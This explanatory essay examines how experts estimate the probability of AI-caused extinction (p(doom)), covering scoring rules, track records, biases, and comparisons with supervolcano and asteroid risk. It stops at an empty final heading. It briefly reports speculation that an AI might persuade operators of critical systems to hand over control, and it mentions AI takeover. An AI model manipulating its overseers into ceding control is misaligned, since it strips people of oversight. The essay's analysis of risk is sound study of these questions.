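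Grey and Segerie likewise report that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into four probabilities, finds no expert survey about them, and fills in illustrative values that are not predictions. It examines how much a planner would pay to remove the risk under different assumptions, which doesn't require knowing the true probability.

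Estimating an event's probability by breaking it into steps can go badly wrong even when the process is familiar. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him an even chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and although a single upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, Silver later accepted that it had been far too low. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as separate hurdles, when a candidate strong enough to clear one was likely to clear the next.

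A forecaster also has to allow for the possibility that her whole model is wrong. Suppose her model puts the risk at 0.01%, she is 90% confident in the model, and she guesses that the risk is 5% if the model is wrong. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%, and over 98% of that comes from her 5% guess. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who take this possibility seriously, as they should, will always end up guessing.

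### Trusting someone's judgement

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their estimates and found ordinary speculation. AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

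The most direct defence of giving numbers anyway is the blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Like other defenders of numbers, he thinks words are too vague. "Unlikely" could describe either a 5% or a 25% chance that people reach Mars by 2050, but a space agency might plan differently for each.

Alexander rejects the complaint that stating a probability implies knowledge nobody has. He replies that a probability was never meant to show how much someone knows. He gives heads the same 50% on a fair coin as on a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

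A government should ask how much new evidence would change a probability estimate, because two equal estimates can call for different handling. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands on one side 80% of the time, but we don't know which side. For both coins, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. After a single head, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 68% for the biased one. The fair coin's probability is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. An estimate of AI risk is more like the one for the biased coin, so a government may prefer rules it can easily change.

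Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. If that seems absurd, he argues, it is because we do know things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But ignorance can also be expressed with other numbers. If we list three outcomes (people flourish, people survive without power, people die) and treat them as equally likely, extinction gets a 33% chance.

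titotal describes a related mistake. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, and because he doesn't want to seem overconfident he puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has led him to overstate the risk 700-fold.

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than one might expect. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept his case for giving probabilities to one-off events. His best evidence that subjective probabilities can be useful is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader would do better with the team's estimate of the chance that a president will be impeached than with a random one. But we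 know the team's forecasts are reliable because people have checked many of them, and nobody has checked a forecast of human extinction.

### Can a track record show who is right?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster who can't explain her estimate of AI risk could justify it by her track record. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on statistical grounds that even a long record is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster estimates the chances of very unlikely events.

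Forecasters commonly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, her Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so scores nearer to zero are better. For the same forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't.

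In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% when the true chance is 0.1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

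Take one event with a true chance of 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing happens, and F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.009. In the remaining case the event happens, and G's score is better by 2.3. On average F leads by 0.0067, or by 0.000081 on the Brier score. But only one question in a hundred has a true chance below 1%, and on all the others F and G give identical forecasts. Averaged over every question, F's lead is tiny:

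- logarithmic score: about 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025
- Brier score: 0.01³ ÷ 3 = 0.00000033

Luck can easily hide a lead this small. If d is F's average lead per question and V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a question, then the number of questions needed is roughly

N = 1.645² × V ÷ d²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence in one direction. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events. The variance of a single forecaster's logarithmic score is 0.25, so the variance of the difference is twice that, 0.5, and N comes to about 2 billion. With the Brier score, V is 0.078 and N is about 2 trillion. Their own lower figures come from a rougher calculation that leaves out constant factors.

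The result is very different if F and G answer the same questions. They then get the same score on 99 questions out of 100, whatever the outcomes, and V falls to about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score.

| Score | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true chances below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
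| Brier | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

These figures assume that F's total lead follows a bell curve. This is only roughly true for the logarithmic score, because the result depends on a few surprises. An exact calculation for that score gives about 140,000 shared questions instead of 110,000.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, and organisers could choose questions about unlikely events. A simpler check is to count how many of one forecaster's unlikely events happen. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, about three should happen. If the true chances are nearer one in a million, almost certainly none will. There would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none if 1% were right.

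Still, only a few dozen of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025. A list of a thousand unlikely events would also have to consist of things like coups, bank failures and epidemics, because there aren't enough possible extinctions to check forecasts against. Such a list could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general. Whether she also exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI depends on how closely such an extinction resembles the events on the list, which is the reference class problem again.

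The tournament tried to avoid the long wait by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. On questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, forecasts made this way have been as good as those made under ordinary scoring. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that on questions about AI, a forecaster who wants the reward could now start from the medians the last tournament published. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything.

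Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI's progress, because forecasters' success in predicting past milestones is evidence of how well they will predict future ones. But it is hard to choose a milestone that matters. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI could do people's jobs.

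### Are the figures inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they work among others who share that belief. People worried about existential risk may be drawn to forecasting in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause within the AI safety community. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls a joke on Twitter that too low a figure could get a person shut out of the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The joke is weak evidence, but it suggests that people inside the community have noticed the pressure to give high estimates.

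Estimates can also spread by imitation. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses that the risk from a newly discovered danger is 5%. Others read this and settle on similar figures, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. A survey that averages these opinions would count one person's guess many times.

Imitation can push estimates in either direction, and so can several of the other biases that titotal lists. People who find extinction distressing may avoid evidence that it is likely, and people tend to expect the future to resemble the present. The public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, but the reason is unclear. Asking for percentages may have raised estimates by drawing people towards familiar numbers between 1 and 100, and the question about odds may have lowered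 them by giving examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is that scoring rules penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave an event a one-in-a-million chance scores −13.8 if it happens, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6. A forecaster who gave it zero would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster unsure of the true figure should report the high end of her range.

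That goes too far. Both scores are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she is unsure, her best report is the mean of her range, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But a forecaster who reports 2.2% isn't inflating her estimate, because the ordinary mean is the right figure for a bet on a single event, for the same reason that it was right for the chains of steps in the last section.

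Selection and group pressure are more serious worries, since they could distort people's beliefs themselves. But nobody has measured how large their effect is, so if they have made an estimate of 10% too high, we don't know whether the right figure is 8% or 0.01%.

### The number nobody states

A common reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor provide an example themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist, which would put their own limit near 0.015%.

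The reply is partly right. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $1 billion and somewhat reduce the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A minister who rejects the rule because its costs exceed its benefits must think it would reduce the chance by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether or not she says so. But this only limits how much she can think the rule would reduce the chance. She needn't have a probability of disaster in mind, and she might reject the rule for another reason, such as a belief that the state has no right to impose it.

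Stating a number makes mistakes easier to catch. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down a national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because the chance of an attack followed by extinction is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times her total. The contradiction would be harder to notice if she had called extinction "very unlikely" and the attack "unlikely".

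Some people who take the danger seriously would still prefer to drop p(doom). *Stop talking about p(doom)* advises naming the exact kind of event with people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. *In partial defence of p(doom)* is more favorable to numbers but says the term isn't worth spreading. It holds that the useful discussion is about why AI is or isn't likely to kill everyone, and that people would copy each other's opinions even if nobody used percentages.

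By September 2026, the estimates had reached a wide public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post, when millions of people learned that AI researchers were discussing extinction risks of 10%, 20% or more. A companion explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor had given a similar warning in 2024, writing that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

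Sienicki and Sienicki are less dismissive, and think a single extinction probability can be informative if its date, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask forecasters to publish the evidence and reasoning behind their figures so that policymakers can judge them. They praise the tournament for doing this, though they reject its numbers. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average.

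## Is the risk from AI like the risk from a supervolcano?

People who doubt that AI deserves special attention sometimes say that a supervolcano could end humanity too. They have a point about the word "possible", which covers both a 1-in-2 chance and a 1-in-a-trillion chance. If the only reason to worry about AI were that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, it would be no stronger than the reason to worry about volcanoes.

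In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the probability that each of several dangers, including AI and supervolcanoes, would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supereruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
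| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |

By Ord's estimates, an existential catastrophe from AI is a thousand times as likely as one from a supervolcano. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

It is tempting to treat the 1 in 10,000 as a measurement and the 1 in 10 as an opinion, since geologists can count eruptions and nobody can count AI takeovers. But counting gives only the frequency of supereruptions. To get from there to the risk of an existential catastrophe, someone also has to estimate how likely a supereruption is to cause one:

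P(catastrophe) ≈ P(supereruption) × P(catastrophe given a supereruption).

### How often supereruptions happen

A supereruption is an eruption of the largest class, 8 on the volcanic explosivity index, and throws out at least 10¹⁵ kg of magma, usually within days or weeks. Each step on the index is a tenfold increase in size, so the smallest supereruption is a hundred times as large as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which was a 6. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, according to Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government. (Anu Narayanan is not Kapoor's co-author.) Most of the 47 happened in the past 50 million years. The latest was at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, and the one before that at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago.

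Dividing 50 million years by 47 gives about one supereruption every million years. That rate is far too low, because erosion destroys deposits and later material buries them. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, tried to correct for the missing eruptions. They took 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years and plotted a running total for each size class. The totals climb faster towards the present because recent eruptions are easier to find. They would climb in a straight line if volcanoes erupted at a steady rate and geologists found every eruption. For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, the researchers used only the recent period in which the record looked complete. For larger ones, they used all 100,000 years and allowed for undiscovered eruptions.

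They also had to deal with rounding. Their scale defines magnitude as

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kg) − 7,

which makes 10¹⁵ kg a magnitude of 8. Recorded magnitudes piled up on whole numbers, and for 163 eruptions the database gave the bottom of a range. An eruption of class 6, for instance, can have any magnitude from 6.0 to 6.9, but the database listed it as 6.0. This made large eruptions look rarer than they are.

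The team concluded that a supereruption happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. The chance of at least one in the next century is then

1 − e^(−100/17,000) ≈ 0.59%,

or about 1 in 170. Taupō erupted longer ago than the average gap, but that doesn't make another supereruption overdue. In the model, eruptions happen at random at a constant rate, so next year's chance is the same however long the wait has been. Rougier and colleagues prefer annual probabilities to average gaps partly because non-experts misread the gaps.

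Willis and colleagues list a very different earlier estimate, also from the rock record, of between 45,000 and 714,000 years, and a newer one of 14,300 years, from layers of volcanic sulphur in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. The newer estimate depends on only three eruptions, and geologists have yet to find the deposits of two of them. Willis and colleagues settle on about 15,000 years.

*Apocalyptic volcanic super eruption that could DESTROY civilisation*, Imperial College London's summary of a talk by one of Rougier's team, takes its title from a Daily Mail headline about the team's result. According to the headline, such an eruption was "much closer than we thought". Scientists had revised their estimate, but the volcanoes had not become more active. Even an eruption frequency estimated from rocks therefore partly reflects how much people know.

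### Could a supereruption end humanity?

No record shows how likely a supereruption would be to end humanity. Flows of hot gas and rock would kill almost everyone within about 100 km. The greater danger is sulphur dioxide, which forms droplets of sulphuric acid high in the atmosphere. The droplets would reflect sunlight for several years, so harvests could fail across a hemisphere or the whole world. Willis and colleagues estimate that between hundreds of millions and billions of people would die, mostly from lack of food. They have little confidence in this range because many of the available estimates are speculation, such as a scientist's remark on a news website.

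Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supereruption this century at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a supereruption this century is 0.59%, his estimate implies that a supereruption would have a 1.7% chance (0.01 ÷ 0.59) of causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the 0.59% but thinks 1.7% is too high should also think Ord's estimate is too high.

Whether the risk from AI is like the risk from a supervolcano depends largely on how much an eruption would cool the planet. Earlier studies estimated 2 to 8°C of cooling (State of the Planet, 2024). *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the cooling would probably not exceed 1.5°C, because larger eruptions produce larger droplets. In the paper's simulations, droplet width grows with the fourth root of the mass of sulphur dioxide, so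 an eruption with 16 times as much makes droplets twice as wide. A droplet twice as wide blocks four times as much sunlight but has eight times the mass, so each tonne of droplets blocks half as much. The larger eruption therefore blocks only eight times as much sunlight, and its heavier droplets fall out of the sky sooner.

However, ancient eruptions leave no trace of how large their droplets were. Simulations by McGraw and colleagues produced anything from extreme cooling to widespread warming, depending on the droplet size they assumed. When they tried four ways in which droplet size might grow with the mass of sulphur dioxide, the maximum cooling was 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5°C. In a conference abstract, *Super-Volcanic Eruptions May Not Cause Catastrophic Cooling* (2024), the same team calls simulations of supereruptions unreliable for this reason. Younger, writing for NASA, quotes a scientist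 outside the team who wants more laboratory work on what determines droplet size.

An online critic of Ord's estimates used these results to calculate the annual probability of human extinction from a supereruption. It is the product of three numbers:

- **An eruption larger than Toba's: 1 in 74,002.** This comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of something that has not happened in n years at 1 ÷ (n + 2).
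- **Cooling of more than 5°C: 0.25%.** The critic gave a 5% chance to each of two errors in the droplet sizes that McGraw and colleagues assumed, and multiplied them.
- **Extinction if the planet cools that much: 1 in a million.** This is roughly the chance that a typical mammal species dies out in any given year, since such species last about a million years.

The result is 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Over a century, that is about 1 in 300 billion, which is 30 million times lower than Ord's figure. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, while the critic counts only extinction in the near term.

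The 1 in a million is the weakest of the three numbers. It describes a mammal species' risk in an ordinary year, not one in which the planet has cooled by 5°C. The critic defends it by estimating that people could still have about 2,180 kilocalories each a day, enough to live on. But this assumes that they share food equally, waste none at home and eat the crops now fed to animals, and a famine might destroy the cooperation this would take. The 0.25% is also doubtful because it treats the two errors as independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 5% and the final figure would be 20 times higher.

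The calculation might also be wrong in some way nobody has noticed. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Ord's figure is right instead should put the risk at about 1 in a million per century, which is about 300,000 times the critic's figure.

A volcanologist who replied to the critic agreed that an eruption on its own was extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but objected to drawing a single number from one new climate study. Tree rings suggest that some smaller eruptions, including one around the year 540, cooled northern summers by more than 1.5°C. Supereruptions also probably last for years, with pauses, so each burst would release less sulphur and form smaller droplets, which cool more per tonne. But the volcanologist objected mainly that the calculation left out how people would behave. Countries might ban food exports or fight over what was left, and the eruption might come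 during a war or a pandemic.

The critic answered that a disaster becomes less likely the more things must go wrong for it to happen. That is true, but an eruption makes export bans and wars more likely, so multiplying their ordinary probabilities by the probability of an eruption would underestimate the danger. The critic also argued that a definite figure had at least prompted detailed objections. This seems right even if the figure is far too low.

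The same volcanologist and a colleague give a much higher probability, about 1 in 6 this century, to an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. Ice cores suggest one roughly every 625 years, which is about a 16% chance per century. The last was Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which killed about 71,000 people, not counting deaths from famine elsewhere. The two volcanologists believe that another could kill far more people now because countries depend on one another for food, but they don't claim that it would cause extinction. Ord's total for all existential risks this century also happens to be 1 in 6, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

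### Tracking asteroids

Scientists can calculate much more about asteroids. An asteroid's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and its mass grows with the cube of its width. At the same speed, one that is ten times as wide hits with a thousand times the energy. Willis and colleagues give these average intervals between impacts:

| Width | Area of devastation | Average interval |
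|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | A city | 100 years |
| About 300 m | A country | 100,000 years |
| About 3,000 m | The whole world | 10 million years |

Astronomers can also find asteroids and work out where they will be decades from now. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km wide, and gives Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century. If none of the tracked asteroids will hit Earth, an impact could come only from the remaining 5%, so the search alone has cut the estimate to about a twentieth of what it was.

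More observations can also raise an estimate for a while. In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell below 0.01% in less than a week.

A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose early observations show that the asteroid will cross Earth's orbit somewhere along a line 1.2 million km long, with every position equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the probability of impact is 1.1%. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 km with Earth still on it, and the probability rises to 3.2%. Further observations shorten the line to 100,000 km and Earth is no longer on it, so the probability falls to almost zero.

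When the estimate was 3%, astronomers could expect that it would probably fall. There was a 97% chance that better observations would take it to zero and a 3% chance that they would take it to 100%, so the average of the possible later estimates was still 3%. A well-founded probability can therefore change a lot.

Even for asteroids, knowing the orbits doesn't tell us whether humanity would survive an impact. An asteroid about 10 km wide struck 66 million years ago and is the leading explanation for the mass extinction that followed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord thinks a similar impact today would carry a high risk of human extinction, while other researchers expect some populations to survive. The risk researcher Seth Baum is unsure how large an asteroid would have to be to make civilisation collapse, and suggests treating any over 100 metres as a possible global catastrophe.

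### What survival rules out

We can estimate an upper limit on natural extinction risk from how long humanity has survived, without modeling droplets or orbits. If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance of surviving T years is about e^(−rT). ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, which used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the annual risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. At that risk, the genus would have had about a 10% chance of lasting the roughly two million years it has existed, and at any higher risk the chance would have been smaller.

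The same reasoning limits the danger of a single eruption. At one every 17,000 years, the genus has lived through about 118 supereruptions. If each had a 1.9% chance of ending it, its chance of surviving them all would be about 10%. The 1.7% that Ord's estimate implies is just below this limit. Ord can consistently hold a somewhat higher figure, though, because his estimate also includes the collapse of civilisation, and early humans had no civilisation.

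According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Baum raises the related caution that the survival record doesn't show how natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Hunter-gatherers didn't depend on grain from another continent, but they also had no food reserves or weather forecasts, so modern people may be more vulnerable in some ways and less in others.

For newer dangers, the record is much too short. The table applies the 10% standard to four periods.

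| What people have survived | Length | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers, as the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 |
| Natural dangers, as *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 1 in 130,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | 2.8% |
| AI since the release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 44% |

Choosing between the first two rows raises the reference class problem again, but either row gives a useful limit. The last row rules out almost none of the views people hold, and it covers only the AI systems people have lived with so far, while the worry is mostly about more capable ones.

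A more philosophical objection is that survivors see a biased record. Nobody would be alive to record humanity's extinction, so people would always look back on a history of survival, however dangerous their world had been.

One way to test this objection is to imagine 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with an intelligent species. After two million years, every species on the safe planets has survived, but only ten species on the dangerous planets have. An astronomer on one of the 1,010 planets with survivors, knowing nothing else, should be about 99% confident that her planet is safe. So survival can be good evidence of safety even though only survivors can notice it. The reasoning is less clear if there is only one inhabited planet, because philosophers disagree about whether a person may treat her own existence as evidence.

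The bias could also affect counts of past disasters. Suppose supereruptions happen at a rate λ and each has a probability q of ending humanity. Survivors will on average find eruptions at a rate of only λ × (1 − q), because they can't look back on any that were fatal. If q is 1.7%, correcting for this only shortens the average gap between eruptions from 17,000 years to about 16,700. If q were 90%, supereruptions would be ten times as frequent as the record suggests. The bias therefore matters only for events that are nearly always fatal. For asteroids, scientists can check the rate against craters on the Moon, because those impacts threatened nobody on Earth.

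### A fact about the world or about our ignorance?

In one online discussion of this comparison, a participant argued that the two probabilities differ in kind. In this view, the volcanic probability is a fact about the world because scientists have observed the frequency, whereas the AI probability describes our ignorance. Perhaps some share of technological civilisations destroy themselves with AI, or perhaps we are confused and it could never happen. Another participant replied that the difference is one of degree, because geology supports some parts of the volcanic estimate but nobody has a record of civilisations that died in supereruptions.

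The reply is more accurate. Ord's figure and his critic's differ by a factor of 30 million, and only a factor of about four comes from counting eruptions. The critic's chance of an eruption larger than Toba's is about a quarter of Rougier and colleagues' chance of any supereruption. The remaining factor of about 7 million comes from the chance that the eruption ends humanity, which is 1.7% on Ord's figures and 1 in 400 million on the critic's. Both of these chances are credences, as a p(doom) is.

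Still, the participant who saw a difference in kind had an important point, because two dangers with the same risk in the first decade can have very different risks afterwards. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of killing everyone in any given decade, whatever happened in earlier decades. Over ten decades, the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Now suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being deadly and killing everyone in its first decade, and a 90% chance of being harmless for good. The risk over ten decades is still only 10%, and if people survive the first decade, no risk remains. AI probably falls somewhere in between, because each more capable generation of systems could bring a danger that earlier ones did not have.

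The difference between the two estimates is better described as one of resilience, meaning how little a probability would change given new evidence. The estimate of how often supereruptions happen is fairly resilient. Another decade of fieldwork might double or halve it, but is unlikely to show that they happen every century or have never happened. The estimated chance that one would end humanity is much less resilient, because a reliable way to work out the size of ancient droplets could change it a great deal.

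Estimates of AI risk should be even less resilient, because companies will build and test more capable systems within a few years, and what those systems do will be evidence. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of discussion did little to change the median estimate of either the sceptics or the worried group. That doesn't make either estimate resilient, because people can also cling to an estimate that has almost no evidence behind it. A resilient estimate is stable because the evidence for it is already strong, like the probability of heads for a coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times.

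### Why RAND would not rank the dangers

In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of the risks from AI, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change and pandemics. Willis and colleagues carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, and asked similar questions about each danger.

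| | Supervolcanoes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions |
| Evidence | Clear that supereruptions happen, limited on their global effects | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Next decade | Risk unlikely to change | Too uncertain to say how much the risk will change |
| Prevention | No credible method | Develop safe systems, or pause development until safety protocols exist |

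Willis and colleagues accepted that multiplying probability by consequence is often useful, but they declined to rank the six dangers that way, partly because they lacked evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists poorly understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Asking experts for their probabilities is a common remedy, but Willis and colleagues doubted that it would work for dangers so new or so poorly understood. They expected to have little confidence in such estimates, whatever the source, for the foreseeable future. They also noted that low confidence does not mean low probability. Someone who distrusts a 10% estimate of AI risk has no more reason to replace it with 0.1% than with 30%.

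Their other reason was that the dangers are too different to put on one scale. They wrote that a single number for each would "submerge more information than it would reveal". For example, people can decide how to build AI, but they can't stop a supereruption. A government also has to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, whereas a supereruption has no benefits worth considering. Even if both dangers had the same probability and death toll, a government would have good reason to treat them differently.

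In a study described in PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, other researchers did compare AI that doesn't share human aims with supereruptions, pandemics and solar storms. They judged that AI most likely poses the greatest risk.

A rough calculation suggests why Willis and colleagues were cautious. If a supereruption has a 1 in 15,000 chance of happening each year and would kill between 100 million and 5 billion people, the average toll is between about 7,000 and 330,000 deaths a year. For AI, the two groups in the 2023 collaboration estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Assuming that everyone would die in such a catastrophe, the sceptics' 0.12% comes to about 125,000 deaths a year, which is within the range for supereruptions. The worried group's 20% comes to about 21 million, more than 60 times the top of that range. Whether the average toll is higher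 for AI than for supervolcanoes, and by how much, depends on whose estimate is used.

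## When does probability times severity tell us what to do?

A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than ten times the roughly 7 million recorded from Covid-19. According to the expected-loss argument, a danger deserves attention in proportion to its probability times what would be lost. An unlikely danger can therefore still deserve attention, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

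A small risk of human extinction can be serious even if averages make sense only for frequent events, such as car crashes, and not for an event that can happen only once. If the risk is 1%, each person alive has a 1% chance of being killed, and most people would take a surgeon's warning of a 1% chance of death seriously. The risk is no less serious because everyone else would die too.

### Pricing a small risk

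To compare such a risk with the cost of reducing it, economists ask what people would pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not an amount that any one of them would accept in exchange for being killed.

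Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that US agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per person, but removing the risk would protect all the years a person has left.

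The American judge Richard Posner made an early case for applying such calculations to the end of the world in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews the book's treatment of four dangers: asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator. Posner thought all four deserved more attention. In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. If the research removed the danger completely, it would be worth the money as long as the chance of an attack was at least 1 in 500,000 a year.

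Posner's figures also show how unreliable prices become at this scale. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to a hostile article in Mises Daily. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, and it makes the death of everyone on Earth cost less than the death of 100 million Americans.

Multiplying probability by severity can mislead partly because economists measure the value of a statistical life from small risks, and that value doesn't apply to large ones. At $10 million per life, multiplication would price a round of Russian roulette, with its one-in-six chance of death, at about $1.7 million. The Harvard Crimson reports Posner's view that most people would want far more, perhaps many billions. People also can't pay more than they have. At the same rate, the lives of 330 million Americans would be worth $3.3 quadrillion, about a hundred times what the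 country produces in a year.

When people decide what their own safety is worth, they presumably have in mind that if they died in a car crash, for example, their children and country would carry on. Extinction would leave nobody to carry on. Barrett (2017) warns in *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk Information* that the usual value of a life may be inappropriate for disasters on a global scale. It seems reasonable to use that value to estimate what a small reduction in extinction risk is worth to the people in danger, but we can't use it to estimate the cost of extinction itself.

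The product is also only as reliable as the probability. The Crimson's writer calculated that Posner's accelerator risk, a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 6 billion people, amounted to 600 expected deaths. The Harvard physicists he consulted rejected the calculation, and one, Gary Feldman, replied that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is not zero.

### How much would be worth spending?

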